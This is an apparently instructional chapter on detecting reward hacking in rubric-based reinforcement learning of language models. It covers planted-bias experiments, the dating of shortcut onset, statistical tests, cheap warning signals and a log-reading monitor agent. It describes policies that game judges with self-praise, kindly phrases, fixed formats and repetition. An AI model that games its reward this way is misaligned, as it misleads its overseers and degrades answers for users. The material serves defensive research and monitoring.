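Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that the same judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality. But the images also scored worse in a separate evaluation, in which GPT-5 counted errors and gave more weight to major ones. The weighted count rose from 5.06 at step 40 to 5.60 at step 60, so even a perfectly consistent judge would probably have failed more items.

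The comparison with the start of training fits their conclusion better. Before training, the error count was 6.02, higher than at step 60, yet the judge marked fewer items as failed. This is only weak evidence because the two measurements used different prompts and criteria.

A developer can test for this kind of drift with an anchor set, a few hundred saved answers that the judge grades again at every checkpoint. If their marks change, the judge has changed, which can happen without warning when a company updates a model without changing its name. If their marks stay the same while those for new answers fall, the cause is in the new answers or in how the judge responds to them. The anchor set can't detect a bias like the one against bulleted lists, because the saved answers don't contain the style that the policy adopted later.

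### Dating the onset with a planted bias

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began, so there is no true date against which to test a method. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL that solves this by planting a known bias:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

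The clean score came from an ordinary rubric judge. A second judge set b to 1 if the answer had a planted feature and to 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, kindly phrases such as blessings, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, for a total of eight settings. In six settings, the policy learned the shortcut, and the reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. The other two runs showed no hacking in the time available.

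Their rule for the onset requires two signals together. The first is the score gap, the average reward minus the average clean score. The clean score cancels out, leaving half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of answers earn it. The second is the share of high-scoring answers (reward of at least 0.99) in which a text-matching program finds the shortcut. The researchers average both signals over five neighbouring steps to smooth out noise.

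No single threshold is obviously right, so they pair each of three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with each of four for the shortcut's share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). For each of the 12 pairs, they find the first step at which both signals reach their thresholds. They take the most common of these 12 steps as the onset, and the earliest and latest form an interval around it.

| Task | Planted feature | Onset | Interval | Odds ratio |
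|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Kindly phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

(The odds ratio measures how closely the shortcut goes together with good answers, as explained below.)

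A narrow interval means that the policy began using the shortcut abruptly. The wide interval for the fixed format reflects a gradual change, so any single date for it is somewhat arbitrary. The intervals show only how much the onset date depends on the choice of threshold, so a second run with a different random seed could easily have an onset outside them.

The rule identifies when the shortcut becomes common, which may not be when quality starts to fall. A policy can overuse a phrase for a hundred training steps before its answers get worse in any other way. A developer therefore needs to date the shortcut separately from the decline in the gold score or the unchecked quality.

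The second date depends on how accurate the gold score is. In CHERRL, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 randomly chosen steps, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is reasonably close, but an average over many steps can't show whether the judge's error grew as the policy changed.

In a real run, the developer can use the proxy-gold gap in place of CHERRL's score gap. The developer should track how much the gap has risen since the start, because the judges disagree from the beginning, and has to identify the shortcuts by reading the answers. A single noisy reading shouldn't set the date. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) counts a shortcut as exploited only if its rate is at least 5 points above the starting level at two evaluations in a row, and takes the first of the two as the onset.

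Evaluations every 20 steps can miss the whole transition. In the health run with particular words, the shortcut grew from 20% to 60% of high-scoring answers in 18 steps. It is sensible to save checkpoints more often than the gold judge grades them, so that the developer can later grade the ones around the change. CHERRL's known dates can also be used to test automatic detectors, including one by the same researchers that reads training logs.

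### Why policies find some shortcuts sooner

The onsets range from step 68 to step 478, although every shortcut earned the same bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues explain the range by how often each shortcut appeared in good answers early in training. They used the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5. For each shortcut, they used an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer contains the shortcut divided by the odds that a poor one does. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones contain it, the ratio is (0.20/0.80) / (0.10/0.90) = 2.25.

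When the ratio is around 1 or higher, training that favours good answers doesn't work against the shortcut and may spread it. When the ratio is well below 1, as with self-praise, the shortcut mostly appears in answers that otherwise score poorly, which holds it back. Within each task, shortcuts with lower ratios took longer to emerge. This evidence comes from only six runs, and the pattern doesn't hold perfectly across the two tasks, since the shortcut of using particular words had the highest ratio but only the third-earliest onset in the instruction runs.

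How often the policy produces a shortcut must matter too. The researchers suspect that two runs showed no hacking because the planted features were rare in answers of that kind. Lyu and colleagues tested this factor directly by fine-tuning starting policies to produce various known shortcuts at different rates. They multiplied the rate at which the policy produced each shortcut by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs with exploitation, the shortcut with the highest product was the first to take hold. The shortcut with the highest acceptance rate was the first in only 6.

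A larger bonus can also make the shortcut spread sooner. In the health run with particular words, the shortcut reached 20% of high-scoring answers at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, step 93 with 0.5, and step 80 with 1.0. For the fixed format, the size of the bonus barely changed when this happened (steps 171, 171 and 169), but the onset under CHERRL's rule moved from step 316 to step 262. Part of that shift probably comes from the rule itself, because a larger bonus produces the same score gap with fewer answers that use the shortcut. Anyone comparing onsets between rewards with different scales should check for this.

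After the onset, the difficulty of producing a shortcut seems to limit how fast it spreads. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded 66% of the time with the fixed format and at least 95% with each of the others. The format was also the only shortcut that spread slowly.

### What the shortcuts cost

Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested each trained policy on a benchmark for its task (IFBench for instructions, HealthBench for health) and on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers to general requests.

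| Trained on | Planted feature | Own task | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Instructions | None | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Health | Before training | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Health | None | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Health | Particular words | 44.4 | 10.5 |
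| Health | Kindly phrases | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Health | Self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |

All six hacked policies did worse on their own task than the policy trained without a planted bias. The three instruction policies also did worse than the model before training, but two of the health policies did slightly better than it, although the shortcut prevented most of their possible gain. Self-praise lowered performance the most on both tasks, even though the policies learned it last.

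Arena-Hard showed little of this decline. Four of the six hacked policies stayed within a point of the starting score. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards some of the same habits as the planted bias. The model also scored only about 10 to begin with, so the test may have had little room to register a decline. A developer who followed only a general benchmark would have missed an 8-point loss in instruction following.

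### False alarms from repeated testing

A developer who checks five qualities at 20 checkpoints makes 100 comparisons with the starting policy. If training has changed nothing and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five comparisons will appear to show a decline. These false alarms tend to come in clusters, because all 20 comparisons for a quality use the same starting score. If the starting policy scored unusually well by chance, every later checkpoint will look worse. Sampling several answers per prompt from the starting policy reduces this risk.

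The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, a result counts only if its p-value, the probability of a decline at least that large by chance alone, is below 0.0005. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but detecting the same decline as reliably as before takes nearly three times as many prompts.

Choosing a few main tests in advance, such as the five qualities at the final checkpoint, allows a less strict correction for multiple testing. The other curves then serve as a guide to where to look. With five main tests, Bonferroni's method requires a p-value of at most 0.01 for each. Holm's method is slightly more lenient and gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its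 threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60, the first two declines are significant under Holm's method, because 0.012 is below 0.0125, but only the first is significant under Bonferroni's. Lyu and colleagues applied Holm's method to their own five main tests.

Using the same prompts throughout makes each test much more sensitive. In an invented example, a policy answers 300 of 500 questions correctly before training and 280 after. If the two scores came from separate samples of questions, a fall this large would happen by chance about 10% of the time. But because the questions are the same, the developer can compare the answers one by one, and finds that 40 went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. If training had no effect on accuracy, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability that at least 40 of the 60 would go from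 right to wrong is about 0.7%.

This calculation is the exact McNemar test. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) uses it to decide whether an updated model is really better than its predecessor. The result in the example would be statistically significant as one of five planned tests but not as one of 100.

### The best checkpoint is partly lucky

Scores move up and down between checkpoints even when nothing important is changing. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that a 1B model's accuracy on a set of science questions varied over a range of 1.7 points during the last 30 checkpoints of its initial training. The highest score on a curve is therefore likely to be partly due to luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) makes the same point about the top scores on public leaderboards.

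If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best score will be about 1.9 points too high on average, and later checkpoints will seem worse by comparison. In Chen and Li's experiments, comparing a model with a predecessor chosen for its high score on the same prompts made the newer model look 1.07 to 1.75 points worse than it was. They treat this bias as a safeguard because it makes a useless update less likely to pass, but it produces false alarms for a developer looking for harm.

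Each peak that Yang and colleagues report is the best of about 30 evaluations, so this bias could explain part of the 3-to-5-point fall in their medical runs. The bias would affect all three model sizes, so finding the fall at every size doesn't rule out this explanation. The falls of 16 to 22 points in science are far too large for luck alone to explain.

One easy precaution is to compare averages over several neighbouring checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues found that this reduces noise, though averaging over a wide span makes it harder to date a sudden change. Another easy precaution is to use the curve only to choose the peak checkpoint, then test that checkpoint and the last one on fresh prompts.

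### Variation between training runs

Even a precise result on thousands of prompts describes only one trained policy. Training again with a different random seed would change the order of the prompts, the answers the policy samples, and perhaps the shortcut it finds. An interval calculated over prompts doesn't include this variation, as *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) notes about its own results.

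Yang and colleagues, for example, ran one medical setting for the 4B model twice with a remedy that leaves out random criteria at each step. The later gold scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for ordinary training, so the remedy's apparent gain was 3 points in the first run and nothing in the second. They ran almost all their other settings only once.

How much runs differ depends on the task and the measure. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), average scores over six mathematics benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points across three GRPO runs. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents trained a small model for several subjects, most standard deviations across three seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but one for code reached 6.9. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two of three runs of the same recipe scored close to 76 and the third scored 68.7,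 although the share of reasoning written in Greek was the same in all three. So even if one quality is stable between runs, a developer can't assume that others are.

A developer deciding whether to release a particular checkpoint only needs to know whether it is worse than the starting policy, and can find out by testing both on enough prompts. To claim that the composite reward causes the decline, the developer has to train several policies with that reward and several with a control reward, and treat each run as one observation.

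An average change in a quality is imprecise when it comes from only a few training runs. If the change has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the 95% margin of error for its average is about ±5 points with three runs and ±2.5 with five. A developer with only one run can still report that this policy's answers became less accurate, but should leave open whether another run with the same reward would also reduce accuracy.

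## Cheap warning signs between full evaluations

Yang and colleagues regraded the model every 20 steps by running two judges on every test answer, and few developers can afford that throughout a long run. When a developer runs a full evaluation every 100 steps and quality starts to fall at a random point, the next evaluation comes 50 steps later on average. If a cheap signal caught 60% of declines about 10 steps after they began, and the scheduled evaluations caught the rest, the average delay would drop to 26 steps (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50).

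A signal is useful for this only if it moves with quality, so each one needs testing against a gold score.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues built a signal from the policy's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. It measures how differently the policy writes when it can read the rubric and when it can't. They calculate it at each checkpoint as follows:

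1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample 10 answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. With the rubric still there, take the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives each answer, and divide it by the number of tokens.
3. Remove the rubric and do the same for the same answer.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3, and average over all 3,000 answers.

Here is an invented example with two answers.

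| Answer | Tokens | Log-probability with rubric | Log-probability without rubric | Difference per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −2.0 | −4.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 10 | −4.0 | −6.0 | −0.2 |

The gap is the average of the last column, −0.35. A typical token is therefore about 70% as likely without the rubric as with it (e to the power −0.35). If the gap is −0.15 at a later checkpoint, the figure is 86%, and the policy's writing without the rubric has become more like its writing with it. With the sign reversed, the gap estimates the per-token KL divergence between the policy's distributions with and without the rubric.

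The method needs no outside judge, though sampling 3,000 answers per checkpoint still takes some computing time.

In each of the four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 across checkpoints. Two quantities that both rise for most of a run will usually correlate highly, so the turning points are better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. With the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through and then levelled off or reversed, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. A 100-step difference is small here because the panel's score was so flat around its peak. In the weak judge's medical run, it was 0.379 at both step 250 and step 350.

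The researchers repeated that medical run with larger policies. The gap and the panel's score peaked together for the 7B and 14B policies, and the gap peaked 75 steps earlier for the 32B policy. Stopping at the gap's peak would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its maximum, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the training judge's peak. So the gap worked as a stopping signal, but in these runs it would have improved on the training judge by less than two points.

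The gap could also close if the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade these answers throughout both weak-judge runs. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, while answers written without the rubric never exceeded 0.38. Longer answers don't explain the result either. In medicine, answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one, yet the gap stalled with the weak judge and kept closing with the strong one.

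The high scores suggest why a judge's errors affect the gap. A policy that can read the criteria mostly does meet them. If the policy learns from a lenient judge to write vague text that only seems to meet the criteria, the answers it writes without the rubric stop getting closer to those it writes with it.

But we can't expect the gap to reveal a quality the rubric omits, because it is measured against answers written to satisfy the rubric. If the rubric ignores length and false statements, those answers may also be long and partly false, and a policy that learns to resemble them will close the gap. In the strong judge's medical run, the gap was still closing at the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the starting policy's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

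### How likely an answer is without the constraint

Yoon and colleagues proposed a signal that doesn't depend on the rewarded criteria, for requests with a constraint that a program checks. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given both the request and the constraint is proportional to

P(constraint met | answer, request) × P(answer | request)

The verifiable reward stands in for the first factor and ignores the second, which is the probability that someone would give this answer if the constraint weren't there. To measure the second factor, the researchers delete the constraint from the prompt and calculate the average log-probability per token of the answer under the starting policy:

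ℓ = (1/T) × Σ ln P(token t | request, earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens. This takes one pass through the starting policy, which many developers already keep in memory for the KL penalty.

One user asked for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence. The starting policy gave about ten short facts, which scored −1.25 on this measure and 5 out of 10 for quality. The trained policy wrote two sentences, one of which only restated the constraint, and scored −5.05 and 2 out of 10.

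The averages for this model, Qwen3-1.7B, moved the same way. The log-probability fell from −1.50 to −5.91, which means the probability of a typical token dropped from about 22% to 0.3%. Judged quality fell from 3.98 to 2.16. The log-probability also fell in the researchers' other four training settings and in the three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints. These results only compare models before and after training, so they don't show whether the measure falls early enough to serve as a warning.

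A higher value isn't necessarily better. When the researchers added this likelihood to the reward, it rose to −0.68, well above its starting level, but quality fell to 1.91. The average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens fell from 71% to 18%. The policy had learned to repeat itself, and because repeated text is easy to predict, each extra copy of a sentence raises the average likelihood.

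Training on a model's probabilities can cause the same problem elsewhere. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and learns from the probabilities a teacher model gives them. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sorted a student's answers into ten groups by the strength of the teacher's signal before training. Groups with a stronger signal were more often correct in one setting, but in another, the answers in the group with the strongest signal were long, repetitive and almost never correct. Such answers were rare at first, but training made them common.

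A developer should therefore watch for movement in both directions. Yoon and colleagues' work suggests a natural range for each prompt, from a lower limit set by the score of the starting policy's answer to the full prompt to an upper limit set by the score of its answer to the request alone. Both limits come from single sampled answers, so averages over many prompts are more reliable. Counting distinct token pairs helps catch repetition.

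This signal can miss factual errors, because a fluent false statement can be very likely under the starting policy, especially if that policy already tended to make it. It is better at catching answers that no longer address the request.

### Length and the number of claims

Word counts are easy to compute, but a developer has to watch for both increases and decreases, since answers got longer in the medical runs and shorter in the instruction-following runs.

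Length can also change steadily while quality rises and then falls, or while different measures of quality disagree. On HealthBench prompts, the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the strong judge wrote answers 51% longer by step 225, when its HealthBench score had risen from 0.212 to 0.293 and was still climbing. An alarm set at 50% growth would have gone off while training looked healthy. It would still have been worth investigating, since rubric-free judges eventually rated the longer answers slightly worse.

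Counting factual claims is more informative than counting words, but it requires a language model to extract the claims and doesn't show which ones are false. The link to the reward also varies between rubrics. The number of claims in an answer correlated with the number of presence-based items it met at +0.44 on the researchers' own prompts, but only +0.17 on HealthBench. A rise in claims is therefore a reason to check a sample for accuracy.

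*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls monitoring one such feature after another a game of "whack-a-mole". Tracking a list of known features is still worthwhile because it takes so little effort, but a policy can always exploit one that isn't on the list.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is near zero when one token is almost certain. Successful training usually lowers entropy, because the policy grows more confident in answers that earn reward. A sudden drop can mean the policy has stopped trying different answers, and a sudden rise can mean it is starting to write gibberish.

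These are faults in the training process, which may or may not come with reward hacking. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's guide to reinforcement learning on small budgets, recommends different checks for the two problems. If entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma suggests looking at entropy, the spread of rewards and answer length. When the reward rises while evaluation scores fall, the guide's advice is to start by checking the reward's components and auditing the policy's behaviour. Verma describes one reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

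A harmful habit may need very little KL divergence. Suppose 10% of the starting policy's answers open with a compliment to the user, and training raises this to 90% without changing anything else. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.8 nats

That is about the same as picking the best of 16 answers, which may well improve them. The number alone can't distinguish the two.

An earlier theoretical paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), showed that a penalty on KL divergence doesn't solve the problem when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are too common to ignore. Test results and rubric scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so their errors can't be heavy-tailed. But the compliment example shows that a policy can still exploit a bounded reward while incurring only a small KL penalty.

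A low divergence can also mean that the policy has hardly learned anything. Yoon and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty on Qwen3-1.7B until quality returned to its starting level. Constraint satisfaction then rose only from 22.2 to 23.0, whereas it reached 41.4 under the ordinary penalty.

### A run in which the usual indicators disagreed

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports all these indicators for a 50-step training run of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 321 prompts with expert-written rubrics. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, supplied the reward. Its scores rose until the middle of the run and then fell sharply.

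| Measure | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score, training prompts | 0.774 | 0.825 | 0.698 |
| Rubric score, 81 validation prompts | 0.756 | 0.795 | 0.629 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 1,158 | 782 | 1,452 |

(The validation scores are from steps 0, 25 and 45. The other rows are averages over the first, third and fifth passes through the data.)

KL divergence stayed below 0.003 throughout, so a developer who relied on it would have seen no problem. But training software often reports divergence as an average per token. If the figure here is such an average, 0.003 amounts to 3 nats over a 1,000-token answer, which is more than enough to allow a habit like the compliments.

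Answer length fell in the first half of the 50 steps and rose in the second. These changes roughly cancelled out, so length had no detectable linear trend (correlation 0.08), although the turn is clear on the curve. Comparing recent answers with those from a few checkpoints earlier is therefore better than relying on a single trend line.

Entropy dropped from 1.0 to 0.3, and in the later passes it fell along with the scores. It was the only indicator that moved roughly as a warning should, but we can't tell from one run how often entropy drops this far without harm.

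The training judge itself gave the falling scores, so a rising reward was not hiding the decline, and a fault in the training run is at least as likely an explanation as reward hacking. Rao and Callison-Burch had a second judge grade only the starting policy and the step-25 checkpoint, so the late decline has no gold score. The run shows that KL divergence and a linear trend in length can miss a large change in behaviour, but it doesn't test how well any of these signals detects overoptimisation.

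### An agent that reads the training log

A more ambitious approach is to have a language model search the log for new habits. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that does this. They tested it in CHERRL, their environment with planted biases, where they know when hacking begins.

The agent receives each answer with its training step, prompt, rubric and total score. The researchers removed the clean score, the bonus for the planted feature and every other clue to the right answer. The agent can read samples, count patterns, run its own Python code and keep a list of hypotheses. In its successful searches, it goes from coarse to fine:

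1. It compares answers from early, middle and late in training.
2. It picks out a habit that has become more common, and counts how often the habit occurs at widely spaced steps.
3. It finds the interval in which the count rises, and reads more steps inside it.
4. It checks high-scoring answers around the suspected onset, then reports a step with its evidence.

If no hypothesis survives these checks, the agent should finish without raising an alarm. In one run on health questions, it noticed that answers from late in training often ended by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more. It counted the phrase across the run and dated the onset to step 91, which matched the reference. This example comes from a single search, while the results below are averages over repeated searches.

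For comparison, the researchers tested a simpler monitor, also based on Qwen3.5-plus. It evaluated each of 16 evenly spaced steps separately, using three answers per step, including the policy's written reasoning.

| Task | Planted feature | Reference onset (interval) | Agent | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Kindly phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | No alarm |
| Health | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | No alarm |
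| Instructions | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | No alarm |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |

The agent found all six cases. Its dates were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the fixed-format run, where the change was so gradual that the agent's date still fell inside the reference interval. The monitor missed three of the six and was off by a total of 217 steps on the others. When given the scores as well, it still missed three, and its total error on the others grew to 300 steps.

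A closing phrase or a line of self-praise can look harmless in one answer and become suspicious only when it appears in most of them. This favours the agent over the monitor, because the agent can compare steps. The agent also used about 17 times as many tokens, and the monitor's widely spaced checks would have limited its precision even if it had recognised every shortcut. A general-purpose coding agent with the same underlying model also found all six cases, with a total error of 198 steps, so much of the advantage seems to come from the ability to search the log freely.

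Thorough searching matters because, with only a few tool calls, the agent tended to date the start of the self-praise close to the end of the run, when it was obvious. In an exploratory trial with a different model, the agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints and put an onset at step 631 instead of step 116.

The test leaves three doubts about using such an agent as an early warning. The agent worked on finished logs, so it could learn what a shortcut looked like from late answers, where it was most obvious, and then trace it back. Those late answers don't exist yet during a live run. All six test runs contained hacking, so the test couldn't measure a false-alarm rate. The agent's descriptions were also sometimes wrong even when its dates were good. For example, it labelled the "feel free" habit as length inflation, so a person still has to read the answers it cites.

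It costs only about 5 cents per run, but it might not work on shortcuts that nobody planted and that leave behind no repeated phrase or layout.

### Why this doesn't contradict the impossibility proof

Moya and colleagues proved that no monitor limited to the training record can tell whether accepted answers include hacks. The agent works from that record, but it found hacks six times out of six because it also used its own knowledge of what good answers look like. For example, a language model trained on enough medical advice can flag a paragraph in which an answer praises itself as probably useless to the patient.

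This knowledge is an assumption about what users want, and it can be wrong. If a company wanted every answer to end with an invitation to ask more, the agent would raise a false alarm about the same log.

By the same reasoning, if a policy starts recommending a wrong dose in fluent, ordinary prose, the agent will probably miss the error unless it can identify the right dose. The probability-based signals also rely on outside standards. The self-internalization gap depends on how well the policy interprets the rubric, and the likelihood measure depends on which replies the starting policy assigns high probability.

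### When to run a full evaluation

A cheap signal should be able to bring a full evaluation forward but never to cancel one. These triggers are a reasonable starting point.

| Signal | Reason to evaluate now | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-internalization gap | It stalls or reverses over several checkpoints | Any quality that the rubric omits |
| Likelihood given the request alone | It leaves the range set by the starting policy's answers | Fluent false statements |
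| Length, claims, repetition | A marked change in either direction | Errors in answers that look the same as before |
| Entropy or KL divergence | A sudden jump or collapse, once the developer has ruled out a software fault | Small habits that earn a lot of reward |
| Log-reading agent | It cites a habit that is spreading among high-scoring answers | Errors that the agent can't recognise |

Developers have to set the thresholds from their own runs. A rehearsal with a known gold score is good for this because it shows how much each signal fluctuates while quality is still rising and how long it takes to change once quality falls. A threshold that triggers a full evaluation at every second checkpoint is too sensitive to save any work.

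When a signal triggers an evaluation, the developer should run the whole set of outside measures, including those that seem unrelated to the signal. If answers suddenly get longer, for example, they may also contain more false statements, or only their length may have changed.

Like the other outside measures, these signals should stay out of the reward. When likelihood became part of one policy's reward, for example, the policy learned to repeat itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that even a measure used for early stopping comes under some optimisation pressure.

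The checkpoint that a developer intends to release needs the full evaluation even if all of these signals look normal, because they could also look normal for a policy that has begun to include one plausible false statement in each answer.

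## Deciding what to do and testing a repair

A full evaluation estimates the change in each quality, with a margin of error. To decide what to do, the developer compares each estimate with a tolerated loss, the largest acceptable decline in that quality. Ideally, the developer sets these limits before seeing the results, because almost any loss can look tolerable when rejecting it means giving up a promising policy.

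### Testing against a tolerated loss

Suppose the largest acceptable loss in factual accuracy is 2 points. The evaluation finds a loss of 1 point, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3 to a gain of 1. The estimate is within the limit, but the true loss could plausibly be 3 points, so the result doesn't show that the policy is acceptable.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare three rules that a developer might apply here.

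| Rule | Release the policy if | Verdict in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | The estimated loss is within the limit | Release |
| No detected harm | The most favourable end of the interval is within the limit | Release |
| Non-inferiority | The least favourable end of the interval is within the limit | Don't release |

The no-detected-harm rule is easier to pass with a poor evaluation, because fewer prompts give a wider interval. In one of their calculations, the true loss is 20 points, the limit is 5 and the standard error is 10. The policy passes the no-detected-harm rule 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1% of the time.

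Non-inferiority tests are common in drug trials. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial bad at detecting differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false pass more likely. For example, a judge that detects only half of all false statements would measure a true increase of 0.4 false statements per answer as 0.2, which is within a limit of 0.3. Before the test, developers can check how many errors the judge misses by planting known errors in good answers.

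An earlier guideline from the European Medicines Agency requires researchers to justify the limit on clinical and statistical grounds. For a language model, the limit should likewise reflect how much the loss would matter to users, even if researchers can't detect a loss that small with the available prompts.

Narrow limits require many prompts. If training changes whether the answer is correct on 12% of prompts, an interval as wide as the one in the example takes about 1,150 prompts. If the observed loss were still 1 point, the policy would pass only with a margin of error below 1 point, which takes more than 4,600 prompts.

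Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They had 35 to 37 test images per digit and a limit of 3 points, and every candidate failed, including some that were more accurate on average than the original. Their test, which makes few assumptions about the scores, would require a measured gain of about 38 points on each digit at a 5% error rate. A model that is already about 95% accurate cannot improve that much.

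### Requiring every quality to pass

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release a product change. The rule mainly requires that at least one success metric improves and that every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test. In a training run, the success metrics would be independent measures of what the training was meant to improve, and the guardrails would be the other qualities on the coverage list. If no success metric had to improve, a policy that had become slightly worse at everything could pass.

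The developer doesn't have to correct for the number of guardrails. A policy that has harmed one quality too much is accepted only if that quality wrongly passes its own test. With a 95% interval, this happens at most 2.5% of the time, however many other tests there are.

Extra guardrails make it harder for a good policy to pass. If five independent tests each pass a harmless policy 80% of the time, it passes all five only 33% of the time. For it to pass all five 80% of the time, each test needs a pass rate of about 96%. With the 2-point limit and 12% of answers changing, reaching that rate takes about 4,100 prompts per quality instead of 2,400.

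Testing many checkpoints calls for a correction for the number tested. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly beyond the limit. Releasing any candidate that passed led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials, compared with 3.0% after correcting for the number of candidates. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the real risk would be smaller than in the simulation. The simplest approach is to choose one checkpoint using the development prompts and test it once on the sealed prompts.

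That final test can end early. Chen and Li stop testing as soon as no possible result on the remaining prompts could change the decision. This saved up to 71% of the evaluation budget on harmful updates.

Small losses can also add up. Five successive updates that each lose 1.5 points would all be within a 2-point limit, but accuracy would end up 7.5 points lower. Comparing every update with the same original model prevents this.

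### Distinguishing a trade from damage

Some losses are necessary for a gain that users want more. An answer that covers more warning signs has to be longer, and a parent may gladly read another 50 words to learn them. A loss is damage if users would rather have the old answers, or if the policy could have made the same gain without the loss.

In the invented run with checkpoints every 100 steps, the gold score rose from 48 to 52 between steps 100 and 200, while false statements rose from 1.0 to 1.5 per answer. Clinicians and patients should judge whether the higher score is worth the extra false statements. Between steps 300 and 400, the gold score fell, false statements rose and answers grew longer, so users gained nothing from the additional training.

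People can accept a loss in one quality for a gain in another only if they can see the loss. A lay reader who prefers a longer answer without noticing that it gives the wrong dose of a medicine hasn't accepted that error, so the developer should mark known errors before asking readers which answer is better. A control run that also rewards the neglected quality can show whether the loss was avoidable.

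### Choosing a response

The measurements point to different remedies.

| Finding | First response to consider |
|---|---|
| The quality rose and then fell | Keep an earlier checkpoint |
| A reference panel rejects much of the training judge's credit | Train or switch to a better judge |
| Judges prefer the old answers only when they can't see the rubric | Add the missing quality to the reward |
| The quality falls although the reward measures it correctly | Give it more weight |

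Keeping an earlier checkpoint takes almost no extra work, but it gives up any later gains and doesn't help if the quality fell from the start of training. A better judge can't protect a quality that the rubric omits. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the stronger judge prevented more than half of the loss in overall quality, but not all of it.

Reweighting suits a reward that gives an important quality too little influence, but other kinds of reweighting can do harm. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in each group. Its late gold score on medical prompts was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. They suspect that POW3R put more pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit, though they ran it only once and in a simplified form.

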